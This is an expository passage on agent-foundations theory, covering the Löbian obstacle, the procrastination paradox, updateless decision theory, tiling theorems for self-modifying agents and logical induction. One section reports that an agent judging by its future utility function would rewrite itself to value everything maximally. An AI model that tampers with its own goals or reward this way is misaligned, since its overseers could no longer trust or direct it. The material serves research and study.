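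That successor can in turn trust one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites the agent is down to T₀ and can't justify an eighth in this way. Starting with T₁₀₀₀ would only postpone the problem. Each rewrite also leaves the agent able to prove less, although it is supposed to be improving. The agent can't even use the argument to justify keeping its present program for another day, because that program uses the same system as the agent, not a weaker one.

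### The procrastination paradox

Another response would be to let T trust itself anyway. Fallenstein and Soares use an example that needs no advanced logic to show what could go wrong. An agent wants a button pressed but doesn't care when. Each day it can press the button, or leave its program unchanged and face the same choice the next day. Its fallback is to press the button.

On Monday, the agent considers leaving the button alone. Tuesday's agent will then either press it or have a proof that a later agent will. If everything Tuesday's agent proves is true, the button gets pressed either way. So waiting is no worse than pressing, and Monday's agent waits. Tuesday's agent reasons the same way about Wednesday's, and so on. No agent ever presses the button, although each day's agent has a proof that a later one will.

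An agent that uses ZFC can't give this argument, because it can't prove that Tuesday's proofs will be true. It presses the button on Monday instead. The Löbian obstacle prevents the paradox here, so a good solution to the obstacle must avoid bringing the paradox back.

Replacing proofs with probabilities is not enough to prevent the paradox. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, an Alignment Forum post, recreates it with a reflective oracle, a device that answers questions about the output probabilities of programs that may consult the same device. Each day's agent must press the button if the oracle gives a probability below 1 to its being pressed later, and otherwise need not. Suppose the oracle gave a probability below 1 to the button being pressed on Monday or later. The probability for Tuesday or later would also be below 1, so Monday's agent would press the button, and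 the probability for Monday or later would have to be 1, which is a contradiction. The same argument applies to every other day. The oracle must therefore give probability 1 every day to the button being pressed that day or later, but no agent is required to press it.

A commenter on the post identified the flaw as a missing base case. The argument puts off the press from each day to the next without showing that the agent ever stops putting it off. If the world will last only ten days, then on the tenth day the agent can't prove that waiting is safe, so it presses the button. An agent that prefers an early press also avoids the paradox. If a press after n days is worth 0.9ⁿ, pressing on Monday is worth 1 and waiting is worth at most 0.9.

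The commenters disagreed about how much an infinite case like this matters. One found it hard to take seriously because infinite situations seem so unlikely. Another answered that people see at once that the button has to be pressed now, so a theory that misses this doesn't capture how they reason. The second view seems more persuasive, because the mistake can also do harm when there is a deadline. An agent with a million days to press the button could wait until the last day, which would be foolish if there were any chance of the button breaking.

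An agent can't always solve the problem by discounting the future either. The post's author asked whether a wonderful civilisation that eventually died out could, if it lasted long enough, be almost as good as one that lasted forever. Someone who answers no can't treat the distant future as negligible.

### Trust limited to certain claims

Fallenstein found a more promising arrangement in 2013, an endless sequence of systems in which each trusts the next, so an agent can keep rewriting itself indefinitely. The systems prove only truths, but each trusts the next only about claims of the form "for every n, such-and-such holds at step n", where a computer could check any single step. "For every n, the AI does not destroy the world in the first n steps" has this form, but "someone will press the button one day" does not, because no finite number of days without a press could refute it. So Monday's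 agent can't conclude that the button will be pressed just because Tuesday's agent has proved it.

Fallenstein and Soares use discounting to put comparisons of expected utility into the permitted form. A rewrite is at least as good as the fallback if, for every pair of finite horizons, the rewrite's utility up to the first horizon plus the most it could gain afterwards is at least the fallback's utility up to the second. Discounting puts a known limit on the later gain, so a computer can check each comparison if the utilities are computable. They consider this a partial solution and describe the general problem as open. They also accept that real agents won't reason about the physical world by formal proof, though they expect proofs to be useful for checking programs.

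The idea of requiring proofs has come up again in programming language research, where Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* argues that we can prove properties of a whole system if the program's changes to itself have to carry proofs. Löb's theorem is an obstacle only when a proof depends on the truth of whatever the new code will prove, so it doesn't prevent proofs about what the new code does, as with the $100 payment limit.

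### Counterfactual mugging

In 2013, Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Demski and colleagues followed up by looking for tiling results about agents that maximise expected utility. They could not use an agent that simply conditions on what it sees and then picks the best act, because such an agent would sometimes prefer to be different. Newcomb's Problem shows this for causal decision theory, and counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov introduced in 2009, shows it more generally.

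In the version that Demski and colleagues use, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, he gives her $100, but only if he predicts that she would have paid had it landed heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

½ × (−$10) + ½ × $100 = $45,

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. If she could, she would commit herself to paying. Now suppose that the coin has landed heads and the predictor asks for his $10. Paying can no longer gain her anything, so causal and evidential decision theory both advise her to refuse. Nesov, in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), used stakes of $100 and $10,000, which make the policy of paying worth $4,950 in advance.

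The agent who refuses has not made a mistake about the coin, since she conditioned on true evidence and her credences satisfied the Reflection principle throughout. Yet before the toss, she would not have wanted to leave the decision to her later self. Good's theorem, that free evidence never makes decisions worse, assumes that what she gets after one result doesn't depend on what she would have done after another. The theorem doesn't apply here because her payment on tails depends on what she would have done on heads.

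Some of Nesov's readers thought it plainly right to refuse, since the coin has already landed. Others replied that anyone who wants to be the sort of person who pays must actually pay when asked. One commenter imagined a second predictor, who rewards only people who would have refused the first. Suppose the agent meets this second predictor with probability p and the first otherwise, and the second gives refusers $100. A policy of paying is then worth $45 × (1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth $100 × p, so she should be a payer only if p is below 9/29, or about 31%. This is a good reason to consider what else one might face before adopting a policy of paying. It is not an objection to choosing policies in advance, because the calculation is a way of making that choice.

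### Updateless decision theory

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, tells an agent to respond to each situation in the way she would have wanted to commit to beforehand. In Dai's first version, UDT 1.0, her response to an observation o is the action a that maximises

E(u | my response to o is a),

where u is her utility. She calculates this expectation with her prior credences, those she had before observing anything. In counterfactual mugging, the prior gives heads and tails a probability of 1/2 each, so she pays.

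Her evidence can still affect what she does, because she can choose different responses to different observations. Demski and colleagues illustrate this with a coin of unknown bias, which the predictor flips several times as a demonstration before the toss that counts. If he predicts what she would do after seeing those same flips, she should pay when the chance of heads is below 10/11. With a uniform prior and ten demonstration flips, k of which land heads, her estimate of that chance is (k+1)/12. She pays after nine heads, when her estimate is 10/12, and refuses after ten, when it is 11/12. If the predictor instead rewards her with a probability equal to her chance of paying, averaged over all the flips she might have seen, she should pay no matter which flips she saw, as in the original problem.

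UDT 1.0 can go wrong when an agent has to coordinate with herself. Suppose she must choose a red or a green button. Someone then erases her memory of the choice, tells her that this is her second try, and asks her to choose again. She gets $10 if she picks green both times, $5 if she picks red both times, and nothing otherwise. If her prior assigns probability q to her picking green the other time, green is worth $10 × q and red is worth $5 × (1 − q). She picks red whenever q is below 1/3, and if q is that low both times, she gets only $5. Dai proposed UDT 1.1 in 2010 to fix this. It chooses the best complete policy instead of one response at a time, so it picks green both times.

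### Two tiling theorems

For UDT 1.1, Demski and colleagues need only one assumption, Policy Fairness, which is that any two policies with the same effective behaviour have the same expected utility. A policy's effective behaviour is what it does outwardly, regardless of whether the agent modified itself to do it. For any policy π, eff(π) is the policy that behaves the same way without self-modification. If π has a robot rewire itself with a soldering iron so that it will turn left tomorrow, eff(π) has it go through the motions with the iron and then turn left tomorrow anyway.

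**Theorem.** Under Policy Fairness, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification.

**Proof.** Let π be any such policy. Since eff(π) contains no self-modification, applying eff to it again changes nothing, so π and eff(π) have the same effective behaviour. By Policy Fairness, they have the same expected utility. So for every self-modifying policy, there is an equally good one without self-modification.

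Some such assumption is necessary because a world could punish agents for staying as they are. Demski and colleagues think it fair to punish an agent for walking east, which it can avoid, but unfair to punish it for running on one kind of chip rather than another. The assumption also excludes some ordinary reasons for self-modification. For example, a program would have a good reason to rewrite itself if it could then make the same choices with half the electricity.

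The theorem shows only that the agent has no positive reason to modify itself. It could still do so if it is indifferent, much as a satisficer may build a successor unlike itself. Demski and colleagues are more concerned that UDT 1.1 chooses its whole policy in a single calculation, so the agent never has to trust its later self. Nobody could build a powerful agent that worked out its response to every possible observation in advance.

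UDT 1.0 is more realistic because it can choose one response while unsure about the others. But an agent with coordination problems, like the one with the buttons, would have reason to turn itself into a UDT 1.1 agent. Demski and colleagues therefore add a second assumption, Policy Coordination. If some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, then each of that policy's actions must look at least as good as the agent's own action in the same situation. The agent who picks red twice violates this, because picking green twice would be better overall but green looks worse to her each time.

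**Theorem.** Under Policy Fairness and Policy Coordination, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action.

The proof again compares the agent's policy with a version without self-modification. Policy Fairness implies that this version is just as good overall, and Policy Coordination implies that each of its actions looks at least as good as the agent's own. Demski and colleagues call Policy Coordination "bold and unjustifiable". It comes close to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good, which a theorem about trust should explain.

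### Trusting a decision rule

They therefore give a further theorem for UDT 1.0, in which the agent reasons about its own decision rule. They assume that any self-modification changes the agent's response to only one observation and doesn't lead to further modifications. Suppose that on Monday the agent considers altering what it will do on Tuesday. The argument then runs as follows, with the name of each further assumption in brackets:

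1. Altering Tuesday's action is worth the same as only pretending to alter it and then taking that action on Tuesday anyway (Fine-Grained Fairness).
2. This is worth no more than the best pair of actions for the two days in which Monday's action modifies nothing.
3. The agent can expect at least as much as that pair is worth if it takes a suitable Monday action and knows only that Tuesday's action will be the one that belongs to the best pair (Faith in Joint Argmax).
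4. Tuesday's part of the best pair is also the action that Tuesday's self will rank highest (Action Coordination).
5. The agent already knows that Tuesday's self will take whichever action it ranks highest (Knowledge of Decision Procedure).
6. So altering Tuesday's action is worth no more than the best action on Monday that modifies nothing.

This result respects Vinge's principle better, because the agent knows how its later self will choose without knowing what it will choose. The weak point is the assumption in the third line. Suppose a chess player has three possible moves, and analysis would show that they give her a 50%, 60% and 70% chance of winning. Before she analyzes them, the assumption requires her to expect at least a 70% chance of winning from "whichever move I find to be best". Demski and colleagues concede that this almost violates Vinge's principle, since the agent must know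 how good its later choice will be, though not which choice that is.

In reality the player might expect only 65%. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a set of online notes on the theorem, works out the effect of such errors. If the agent undervalues its later choice by at most ε, any incentive to modify itself is also at most ε. That incentive disappears only if the error shrinks towards zero as the agent learns, for every available modification at once.

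Demski and colleagues also doubt that the limits on self-modification are realistic, though they expect some limits to remain in any realistic theorem about learning agents. An agent can't learn from experience how good a permanent change to itself is, because it never reaches a time when all the consequences have occurred.

Another difficulty is that an updateless agent relies heavily on its prior. A uniform prior is reasonable for a coin, but an agent's first credences about mathematical questions may be almost arbitrary, because it hasn't yet had time to think. A commitment that seemed wise given those credences could look absurd after an hour of calculation. Demski and colleagues would like the agent to act as though it had updated on its calculations whenever that is advantageous, but they have no complete account of how it could.

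### Small errors that compound

All three theorems concern agents that choose the best option by their own credences. Everitt and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about such agents by a different method in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). In their model, the agent chooses at each step an action in the world and the policy it will use at the next step. They found that the result depends on how the agent evaluates its future.

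If an agent that can modify itself judges future events by whatever utility function it will have by then, it will give itself one that assigns the highest possible value to everything. If it ignores the effect of self-modification on its later actions, it sees no difference between modifying itself and not, so it may do either. The safe agent predicts how each modification would change its behaviour and judges the results by its present utility function. Everitt and colleagues proved that if this agent starts out perfectly rational, replacing its later policy with its original one would not change its expected utility, so its later policies are no worse than the first. The result assumes that the agent's beliefs and utilities don't depend on self-modification as such, which serves much the same purpose as the fairness assumptions.

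Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens if the agent is only nearly rational. Their agent gets a utility between 0 and 1 at each step and discounts the future by a factor of γ per step, so the most it could ever expect is 1/(1−γ). They define an ε-optimiser as an agent whose choice has an expected value within ε of the best available. If the agent is an ε-optimiser at the start, its policy at step t may fall short of the original one, in expected future value, by as much as

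min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ)).

Suppose the policy at step t loses δ in expected value from then on. Discounted to step 1, this loss is γ^(t−1) × δ. An ε-optimiser can lose at most ε as measured from step 1, so δ can be at most ε/γ^(t−1). It also can't exceed 1/(1−γ), the most expected value any policy can lose.

If γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.01, the agent can expect at most 10, and its initial error is a thousandth of that. The possible loss reaches about 0.1 by step 23, about 1 by step 45, and the full 10 by step 67. Heavier discounting speeds this up. If γ is 0.5, the agent can lose everything by step 9. Tětek and colleagues show that the worst case can be about this bad, within a factor of γ.

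An adapted version of one of their examples shows how an agent could make such a mistake. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the agent will see a red light after its first action, and that its next action then determines whether it gets a utility of 1 or 0 at every later step. If γ is 0.9, an agent that modifies itself to choose wrongly after a red light would lose 9 units of utility, discounted to today, if the light turned red. The expected loss is only 0.009, so an agent with an ε of 0.01 may adopt the modification. If the light does turn red, it will then get a utility of 0 at every later step. An agent that can't modify itself, and that stays within ε of the best choice at every step, would not make this mistake, because once it saw the red light, choosing wrongly would reduce its expected utility by far more than 0.01.

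With discounting, the total loss is at most ε, so it matters little to designers who care as little about the future as the agent's discount factor implies. But if they included discounting only because planning far ahead is too hard to compute, the later losses could matter to them a great deal. The result is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues say that not every such agent will do this badly. Their model also lets the agent make any modification at any time and leaves out people who might notice the problem and correct it.

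An agent with mistaken beliefs or goals doesn't deteriorate in this way if it always chooses the option it judges best. Suppose its utility function differs from the correct one by at most ε at each step. It can lose up to 2ε/(1−γ), which is 0.2 with the same figures, but this limit is no higher at step 1,000 than at step 1. Similar fixed limits apply if its beliefs about the world are slightly wrong or its discount factor is too low. The agent keeps its original mistakes but doesn't add to them, because it has no reason to adopt a policy that is worse by its present standards.

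These results suggest that, for an agent that will rewrite itself many times, choosing reliably matters more than starting with exactly the right beliefs. An agent that knew it made small errors of choice might modify itself less often. Tětek and colleagues leave this open, but they point out that in their model such knowledge would not necessarily help, because the agent's reasoning about its errors would be subject to the same errors.

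## Logical inductors and their beliefs about their later beliefs

An agent that can't prove its later reasoning sound may still have good reason to trust it. For example, someone who starts a long calculation expects the answer she reaches in an hour to be better than her guess now. To describe this trust precisely, we need a theory of credences that change through thought alone. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes one, based on a kind of reasoner called a logical inductor, whose credences in mathematical claims improve as it computes. The paper proves that a logical inductor's present credences come to agree with what it expects to believe later.

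### Why computing is not conditioning

Conditioning on a theorem E leaves the probability of any claim A unchanged. The probability axioms already give E a probability of 1, so P(A and E) / P(E) is just P(A). On this account, a mathematician learns nothing by proving E.

The axioms also require a claim to be at least as probable as any claim that implies it. Ian Hacking in 1967, and later Paul Christiano, suggested that an agent may ignore this requirement until she has proved the implication. But as Garrabrant and colleagues point out, this doesn't tell her what credence to hold in the meantime.

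The betting argument for the axioms also sets too high a standard. De Finetti's bookie may use any logical fact, so he can beat anyone who doesn't know them all. If a woman gives a credence of 1/10 that some remote digit of pi is a 3, and the bookie has calculated that it is a 7, he can sell her a bet on 3 for 0.10 and be certain to keep the money. He wins because he has computed more than she has, even though her credence was reasonable. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore consider only bookies with limited computing time, and require only that none of them can win an unlimited amount while risking a limited one.

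### Prices, proofs and traders

In the logical induction model, every mathematical sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. On each day n, the reasoner sets a price for every sentence and must buy or sell at that price. The price of A on day n, written Pₙ(A), is the reasoner's credence in A. Meanwhile, a slow process publishes theorems. For instance, by day n it might have published every theorem with a proof of at most n characters in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers.

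A trader is a program that places orders each day in response to the prices so far, including that day's. It is efficient if the time it needs to write its instructions for day n grows no faster than a fixed power of n. Its orders must also vary continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in price can't turn a large purchase into a large sale.

A trader can profit without knowing whether a sentence is true, or even what it is about. If the price of A is 0.4 and the price of "it is not the case that not-A" is 0.5, a trader can buy the first and sell the second, because the two must end up with the same value.

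Garrabrant and colleagues decide whether a trader has beaten the reasoner by valuing the trader's holdings in every plausible world. A plausible world is any assignment of true and false to sentences that obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems published so far. The trader exploits the prices if its net worth, across all days and plausible worlds, never falls below some fixed amount but has no upper limit.

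Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.5 forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the process publishes the theorem, the trader might lose everything it has spent. After that, it gains 50 cents a day without further risk, so it exploits the prices. A trader can also profit from sentences that the axioms never settle. Suppose it spends $5 on ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents. Once the process publishes "A or B", the shares are worth at least $10.

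A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader can exploit. This is weaker than avoiding every Dutch book, since a trader can win a million dollars from a logical inductor as long as the trader's winnings eventually stop growing.

### Setting prices that no trader can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm that produces such prices for any process that publishes theorems. The algorithm first builds a list that includes every efficient trader by pairing every program with every time limit of the permitted kind. If the program in the kth pair produces a valid set of orders for day n within its limit, the algorithm uses them. Otherwise, that trader does nothing that day.

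The algorithm then caps each trader's losses. For every whole number b, it makes a copy of the trader with a budget of $b, and scales down the copy's orders whenever they could cost it more than it has left in some plausible world. It combines all the copies into one large trader, giving weight 2^(−k−b) to the copy of trader k with budget b. The most that the combined trader can lose is

Σₖ Σ_b 2^(−k−b) × b = 2.

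If any efficient trader exploited the prices, one of its copies would have a large enough budget to exploit them too. A fixed fraction of that copy's winnings would go to the combined trader, and these winnings would eventually outweigh any losses from the other copies. So the combined trader would also exploit the prices.

The last step is to choose prices that prevent this. Take a single sentence, and let T(p) be the number of shares that the combined trader would buy at price p, with a negative number for a sale. The algorithm looks for a price that satisfies

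p = max(0, min(1, p + T(p))).

For example, if T(p) = 0.6 − p, the solution is p = 0.6, where the trader neither buys nor sells. If no such price lies strictly between 0 and 1, the trader buys at $1 or sells at $0, and it can't profit from either. With many sentences, the algorithm has to solve one such equation for each price, and the solutions depend on one another. Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees a joint solution because the orders vary continuously with the prices.

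The algorithm searches for fractions close enough to this solution that the combined trader can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n. Its total gain stays below $1, so it doesn't exploit the prices, and therefore no efficient trader does.

### Learning faster than the proofs arrive

A logical inductor's price for each sentence converges to a limit, and these limits obey the probability axioms. A logical inductor can also assign high prices to theorems long before their proofs appear, which a reasoner that only waited for proofs could not do. If an efficient program writes out a list of theorems A₁, A₂ and so on, then Pₙ(Aₙ), the price of the nth theorem on day n, tends to 1, even if each proof takes another million years to appear. Otherwise, a trader could make unlimited profits by repeatedly buying a share in one of these theorems for less than, say, 0.99 and waiting for the proof.

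Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who, after verifying enough of his colleague Srinivasa Ramanujan's claims, could come to trust new ones before checking them. When a list has no pattern a trader could use, the prices reflect frequencies instead. If no efficient method can predict certain remote digits of pi, the price on day n of "the nth of these digits is a 7" approaches 0.1 as n grows. Each statement's price moves to 0 or 1 only after someone could have calculated the digit.

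Logical inductors can also form sensible beliefs about whether programs halt, although Turing proved that no program can determine this in every case. If an efficient program lists programs that all halt, the price on day n of "the nth one halts" tends to 1 as n grows, however long the listed programs run. If the listed programs all run forever, the axioms may be too weak to prove it, and the price may not tend to 0. But the price on day n of "the nth one halts within 2ⁿ steps" tends to 0, and the same is true for any other computable function in place of 2ⁿ.

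### Knowing today's prices

A logical inductor's prices are the output of a program. Arithmetic can describe programs, so it can express sentences about the prices, such as "on day n, the price of Aₙ is between 0.5 and 0.7". The introspection theorem shows that a logical inductor comes to price such sentences correctly.

Take any efficiently computable list of sentences Aₙ, any limits a and b, and any efficiently computable margins δₙ that shrink to 0. Then there are errors εₙ, also shrinking to 0, such that:

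- if Pₙ(Aₙ) is between a + δₙ and b − δₙ, then Pₙ("a < Pₙ(Aₙ) < b") > 1 − εₙ;
- if Pₙ(Aₙ) is not between a − δₙ and b + δₙ, then Pₙ("a < Pₙ(Aₙ) < b") < εₙ.

This holds because traders can see the prices. If the price of Aₙ is 0.6 and shares in "the price of Aₙ is between 0.5 and 0.7" cost 40 cents, a trader who sees the price can buy a share and wait for the process to confirm the statement. The theorem does not apply when the price is within δₙ of a or b. This exception is necessary because some sentences force the price towards such a boundary.

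### A sentence about its own price

Let Cₙ be the sentence "on day n, the price of this sentence is below 0.8". Gödel's methods guarantee that such a sentence exists. No price can match its truth value. At a price of 0.79, Cₙ is true and a share of it is worth $1, while at 0.8, Cₙ is false and the share is worth nothing.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the price of Cₙ on day n tends to 0.8. More generally, for any fraction p between 0 and 1, the price of the sentence "This sentence's price today is below p" tends to p.

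If the price didn't tend to 0.8, it would be at least some fixed distance away on infinitely many days. Suppose it was 0.7 or lower on infinitely many days. A trader could buy one share at any price up to 0.7, gradually smaller amounts at higher prices, and none at 0.8 or above. Every share it bought would turn out to be worth $1, so it would gain at least 20 cents a share. By waiting for each sentence to be settled before buying again, it could limit its risk and still gain without limit. If the price was 0.9 or higher on infinitely many days, a trader could profit by selling. The same argument works for every other distance from 0.8.

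The price can still be slightly above or below 0.8. A trader would profit from buying a whole share at 0.7999 and selling one at 0.8, but its orders have to vary continuously with the price, so it must trade very little when the price is that close to 0.8. If the proportion of true sentences in the list converges, it converges to 80%. The price is then just below 0.8 on about four days in five, and no efficient trader can profit by finding a pattern in which days these are.

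This is also how a logical inductor would treat the woman who will go to the gym exactly when she is less than half sure that she will. If she were in this situation every day, the inductor's price for her going would tend to 1/2, sometimes just below it and sometimes just above. The price would still be far from the truth each day, as the diagonal argument requires, but it would have no systematic bias that an efficient trader could exploit.

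### Expecting a price that isn't known yet

A reasoner can have an expectation about its later credence without knowing what that credence will be. The later credence is a price, a definite number that a known program will output. The Alignment Forum post *logical induction incomplete* explains that one can do mathematics with a number before knowing its value.

Garrabrant and colleagues define the expected value of an unknown number X between 0 and 1 using the prices of sentences about it:

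Eₙ(X) = (1/n) × [Pₙ("X > 0") + Pₙ("X > 1/n") + … + Pₙ("X > (n−1)/n")].

Suppose that on day 4 the prices of "X > 0", "X > 1/4", "X > 1/2" and "X > 3/4" are 1, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. The expected value of X is their average, 0.6.

A deferral function f specifies which later day, f(n), the reasoner is asking about on day n. This day must come after day n, and the time it takes to calculate f(n) can't grow faster than some fixed power of f(n). The functions n + 1, 2n and 2ⁿ all qualify. A function that gives n + 1 or n + 2 depending on some extremely remote digit of pi doesn't qualify if there is no quick way to find the digit, because the day would arrive long before a trader could work out that it was the right one.

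Write m for f(n), and read ≈ as "the difference tends to 0 as n grows". For any efficiently computable list of unknown numbers Xₙ between 0 and 1, Garrabrant and colleagues proved that

Eₙ(Xₙ) ≈ Eₙ(Eₘ(Xₙ)).

They call this Expected Future Expectations. It means that the reasoner's present estimate comes to match the estimate it expects to have on the later day. If Xₙ is 1 when Aₙ is true and 0 when it is false, the result becomes

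Pₙ(Aₙ) ≈ Eₙ(Pₘ(Aₙ)),

which they call No Expected Net Update. This is the expectation form of the Reflection principle, extended to learning by thought alone, which Skyrms's argument for black-box learning covered only in part.

### The trading argument

The second result follows from introspection and a simple trade. Besides shares in Aₙ, a trader can buy a bundle that pays approximately the day-m price of Aₙ. It contains 1/n of a share in each of the sentences "Pₘ(Aₙ) > 0", "Pₘ(Aₙ) > 1/n" and so on. Its price today is Eₙ(Pₘ(Aₙ)).

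Suppose a share in Aₙ costs 0.40 today and the bundle costs 0.50, so the reasoner expects its credence to rise by 0.10. The trader then proceeds as follows:

1. Today it buys the share for 0.40 and sells the bundle for 0.50, which leaves it with 0.10.
2. It waits until day m. By introspection, the reasoner then knows its own price for Aₙ, so the share and the bundle cost almost the same.
3. It sells the share and buys back the bundle, at almost no net cost.

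If the price of Aₙ has risen to 0.93 by day m, the trader receives about 0.93 for the share and pays about 0.93 for the bundle. If the price has fallen to 0.07, the trader receives and pays about 0.07. In both cases the trader keeps about 0.10, whether or not Aₙ is true.

If the gap was at least 0.10 in this direction on infinitely many days, the trader could repeat the trade forever. It would hold only one share and one bundle at a time, so its possible losses would be limited while its gains would not. If the bundle was the cheaper of the two, it would do the reverse. Since no efficient trader can exploit a logical inductor, the gap must shrink to 0. (A full proof also has to make the orders continuous, which the trader can do by trading smaller amounts as the gap narrows.)

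This argument resembles the Dutch book argument for the Reflection principle, but it avoids Rescorla's objection that perhaps neither the bookie nor the agent knows the agent's later credences. It does so because traders can read every price, and the introspection theorem shows that the reasoner's beliefs about its own prices become accurate.

The expectation form of the principle was too weak to rule out the woman who overreacts to the sky, whose errors cancel on average. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore also proved a conditional version. Let wₘ be any weight between 0 and 1 that an efficient trader could calculate from the prices up to day m, as a continuous function of them. Then

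Eₙ(Xₙ × wₘ) ≈ Eₙ(Eₘ(Xₙ) × wₘ).

The weight can pick out cases where the later credence is close to some value r. If the reasoner gives those cases a probability that doesn't shrink to 0, its current credence in Aₙ, given that its later credence will be close to r, must also come close to r. In the long run, a logical inductor can't expect to overreact in any way that an efficient trader could describe.

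### Self-trust and the smoothed threshold

The self-trust theorem is, roughly, that the reasoner's present credence in A, conditional on its later credence in A being above p, is at least p. The theorem has the same form as Dorst's condition Trust but requires a different kind of threshold.

Consider the sentence B, "on day m, the price of this sentence will be below 0.5". If its price on day m will be 0.5 or higher, B is certainly false. A sharp version of self-trust would still require the reasoner to give B a credence of at least 0.5 conditional on that price. The reasoner can see in advance that its later self will be mistaken in this case, so it shouldn't defer to that later self.

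Garrabrant and colleagues replace the sharp threshold with a gradual one. For a small width δ, they define

- Ind(x > y) = 0 if x is at most y;
- Ind(x > y) = (x − y)/δ if x is between y and y + δ;
- Ind(x > y) = 1 if x is above y + δ.

With a threshold of 0.5 and a width of 0.01, a later price of 0.5 counts for nothing, 0.505 counts for half, and 0.52 counts in full. The self-trust theorem is then

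Eₙ(1(Aₙ) × Ind(Pₘ(Aₙ) > p)) ≳ p × Eₙ(Ind(Pₘ(Aₙ) > p)),

where 1(Aₙ) is 1 if Aₙ is true and 0 otherwise, and ≳ means that any shortfall on the left tends to 0. The width may also shrink to 0 as n grows, provided an efficient program can calculate it.

Suppose p is 0.9 and the expected value of Ind is 0.2, so the reasoner sees roughly a 20% chance that the later price of Aₙ will be above 0.9. It must then give a credence of at least about 0.18 to Aₙ being true *and* having a later price above 0.9, because 0.18 divided by 0.2 is the required 0.9. This can hold even if the reasoner thinks today that Aₙ is unlikely.

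The proof again starts from the later day, m, when the reasoner knows its own price and therefore the value of Ind. Since Ind is 0 unless the price is above p, the expected value of 1(Aₙ) × Ind on that day is at least about p × Ind. If the reasoner failed to anticipate this on day n, a trader could profit from the difference, as before.

The gradual threshold removes the difficulty with B. The later price of B will be so close to 0.5 that, even if it is slightly higher, Ind is almost 0. Both sides of the inequality tend to 0, so the theorem doesn't require the reasoner to believe something false. If the threshold is 0.49 instead, the later price will clearly exceed it, and the theorem requires a credence in B of at least about 0.49. That is reasonable, because the reasoner can't tell whether the later price will be above or below 0.5. The reasoner can therefore trust its later self in general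 while recognising exactly when that self will be wrong.

### Trusting its own axioms

Löb's theorem prevented the agents that act only on proofs from trusting successors that use the same proof system. A logical inductor can come to trust its axioms without proving them consistent. If its theorems come from Peano arithmetic, and Peano arithmetic is consistent, then the price on day n of "no proof of at most 2ⁿ symbols leads to a contradiction" tends to 1 as n grows. The same is true for any computable function in place of 2ⁿ. The inductor can come to trust a stronger system in the same way, such as ZFC set theory, if that system is consistent.

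A much cruder reasoner could match this by assuming that every system is consistent until someone finds a contradiction. But a logical inductor can learn to distrust inconsistent systems before then. If an efficient program lists such systems, the inductor's price on day n for "the nth system is consistent" tends to 0 as n grows, however long the shortest proofs of contradiction are.

None of this conflicts with Löb's theorem, because a price close to 1 is not a proof. The price of the claim that Peano arithmetic is consistent, with no limit on proof length, converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. An agent that needed certainty before rewriting itself therefore still could not do so, but one willing to act on high credences could if it accepted some risk each time.

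### Guarantees without dates

All these theorems describe the reasoner's credences as n grows without limit, so they don't establish when those credences will become trustworthy. If a logical inductor's prices for the first billion days were replaced with random numbers, it would still be a logical inductor, since no trader could win an unlimited amount in that time. The criterion therefore doesn't restrict what a reasoner believes on any particular day.

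No program can calculate how long to wait for a theorem's price to get close to 1. Suppose a program could take any sentence A and any margin ε and return a day after which, if A is a theorem, its price is always above 1 − ε. We could then decide whether any sentence is a theorem by running two searches at once. One would look for a proof. The other would try smaller and smaller margins, looking for a day after the calculated one on which the price is at or below 1 − ε. If A is a theorem, only the first search succeeds. If it isn't, its price converges to something below 1, so the second eventually succeeds. But no program can decide this for every sentence, so the supposed program can't exist.

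A reasoner that judges its reliability from its past record instead can be misled, even if it keeps good records. Garrabrant and colleagues describe sentences that come in clusters of 1, 10, 100 and so on. The sentences in a cluster are either all true or all false, depending on whether some unpredictable digit of pi is even. Until the digit is known, a credence of 1/2 in each sentence is sensible. But if a cluster of a billion sentences is true, at least 90% of all the sentences so far are true, and a credence of 1/2 looks far too low. If the next cluster of ten billion is false, the proportion drops to 10% or less, and the same credence looks far too high.

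The theorems do rule out lasting bias when the reasoner gets good feedback, which means roughly that an efficient program can find out how each prediction turned out before the next one is due. The clusters don't provide this, because the reasoner has to assign probabilities to all the sentences in a cluster before it learns whether any of them is true.

The algorithm is also far too slow to use. It finds its prices by trying one set after another and checking each against every possible combination of true and false sentences. With only 30 sentences, it has to check each set of prices against about a billion combinations. Garrabrant and colleagues say they didn't intend it for practical use, and compare it to Ray Solomonoff's ideal method of prediction, which no computer can run but which has influenced practical methods. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents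 logical induction as one answer to the problem of assigning probabilities to unproved statements.

The logical induction algorithm is slow, but this doesn't undermine the main theoretical result. Logical inductors show that a computable reasoner can, at least in the long run, have accurate beliefs about its own credences and trust its later ones without falling into paradox. The impossibility proofs had left open whether this could be done.

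### What self-trust leaves open

Like the Reflection principle, No Expected Net Update fixes only the average of the reasoner's possible later credences, so it doesn't determine how much the reasoner will learn or which way its opinion will move. The algorithm also has no way to choose which questions to work on. Someone who wanted to know whether Goldbach's conjecture was true couldn't direct it to work on that one.

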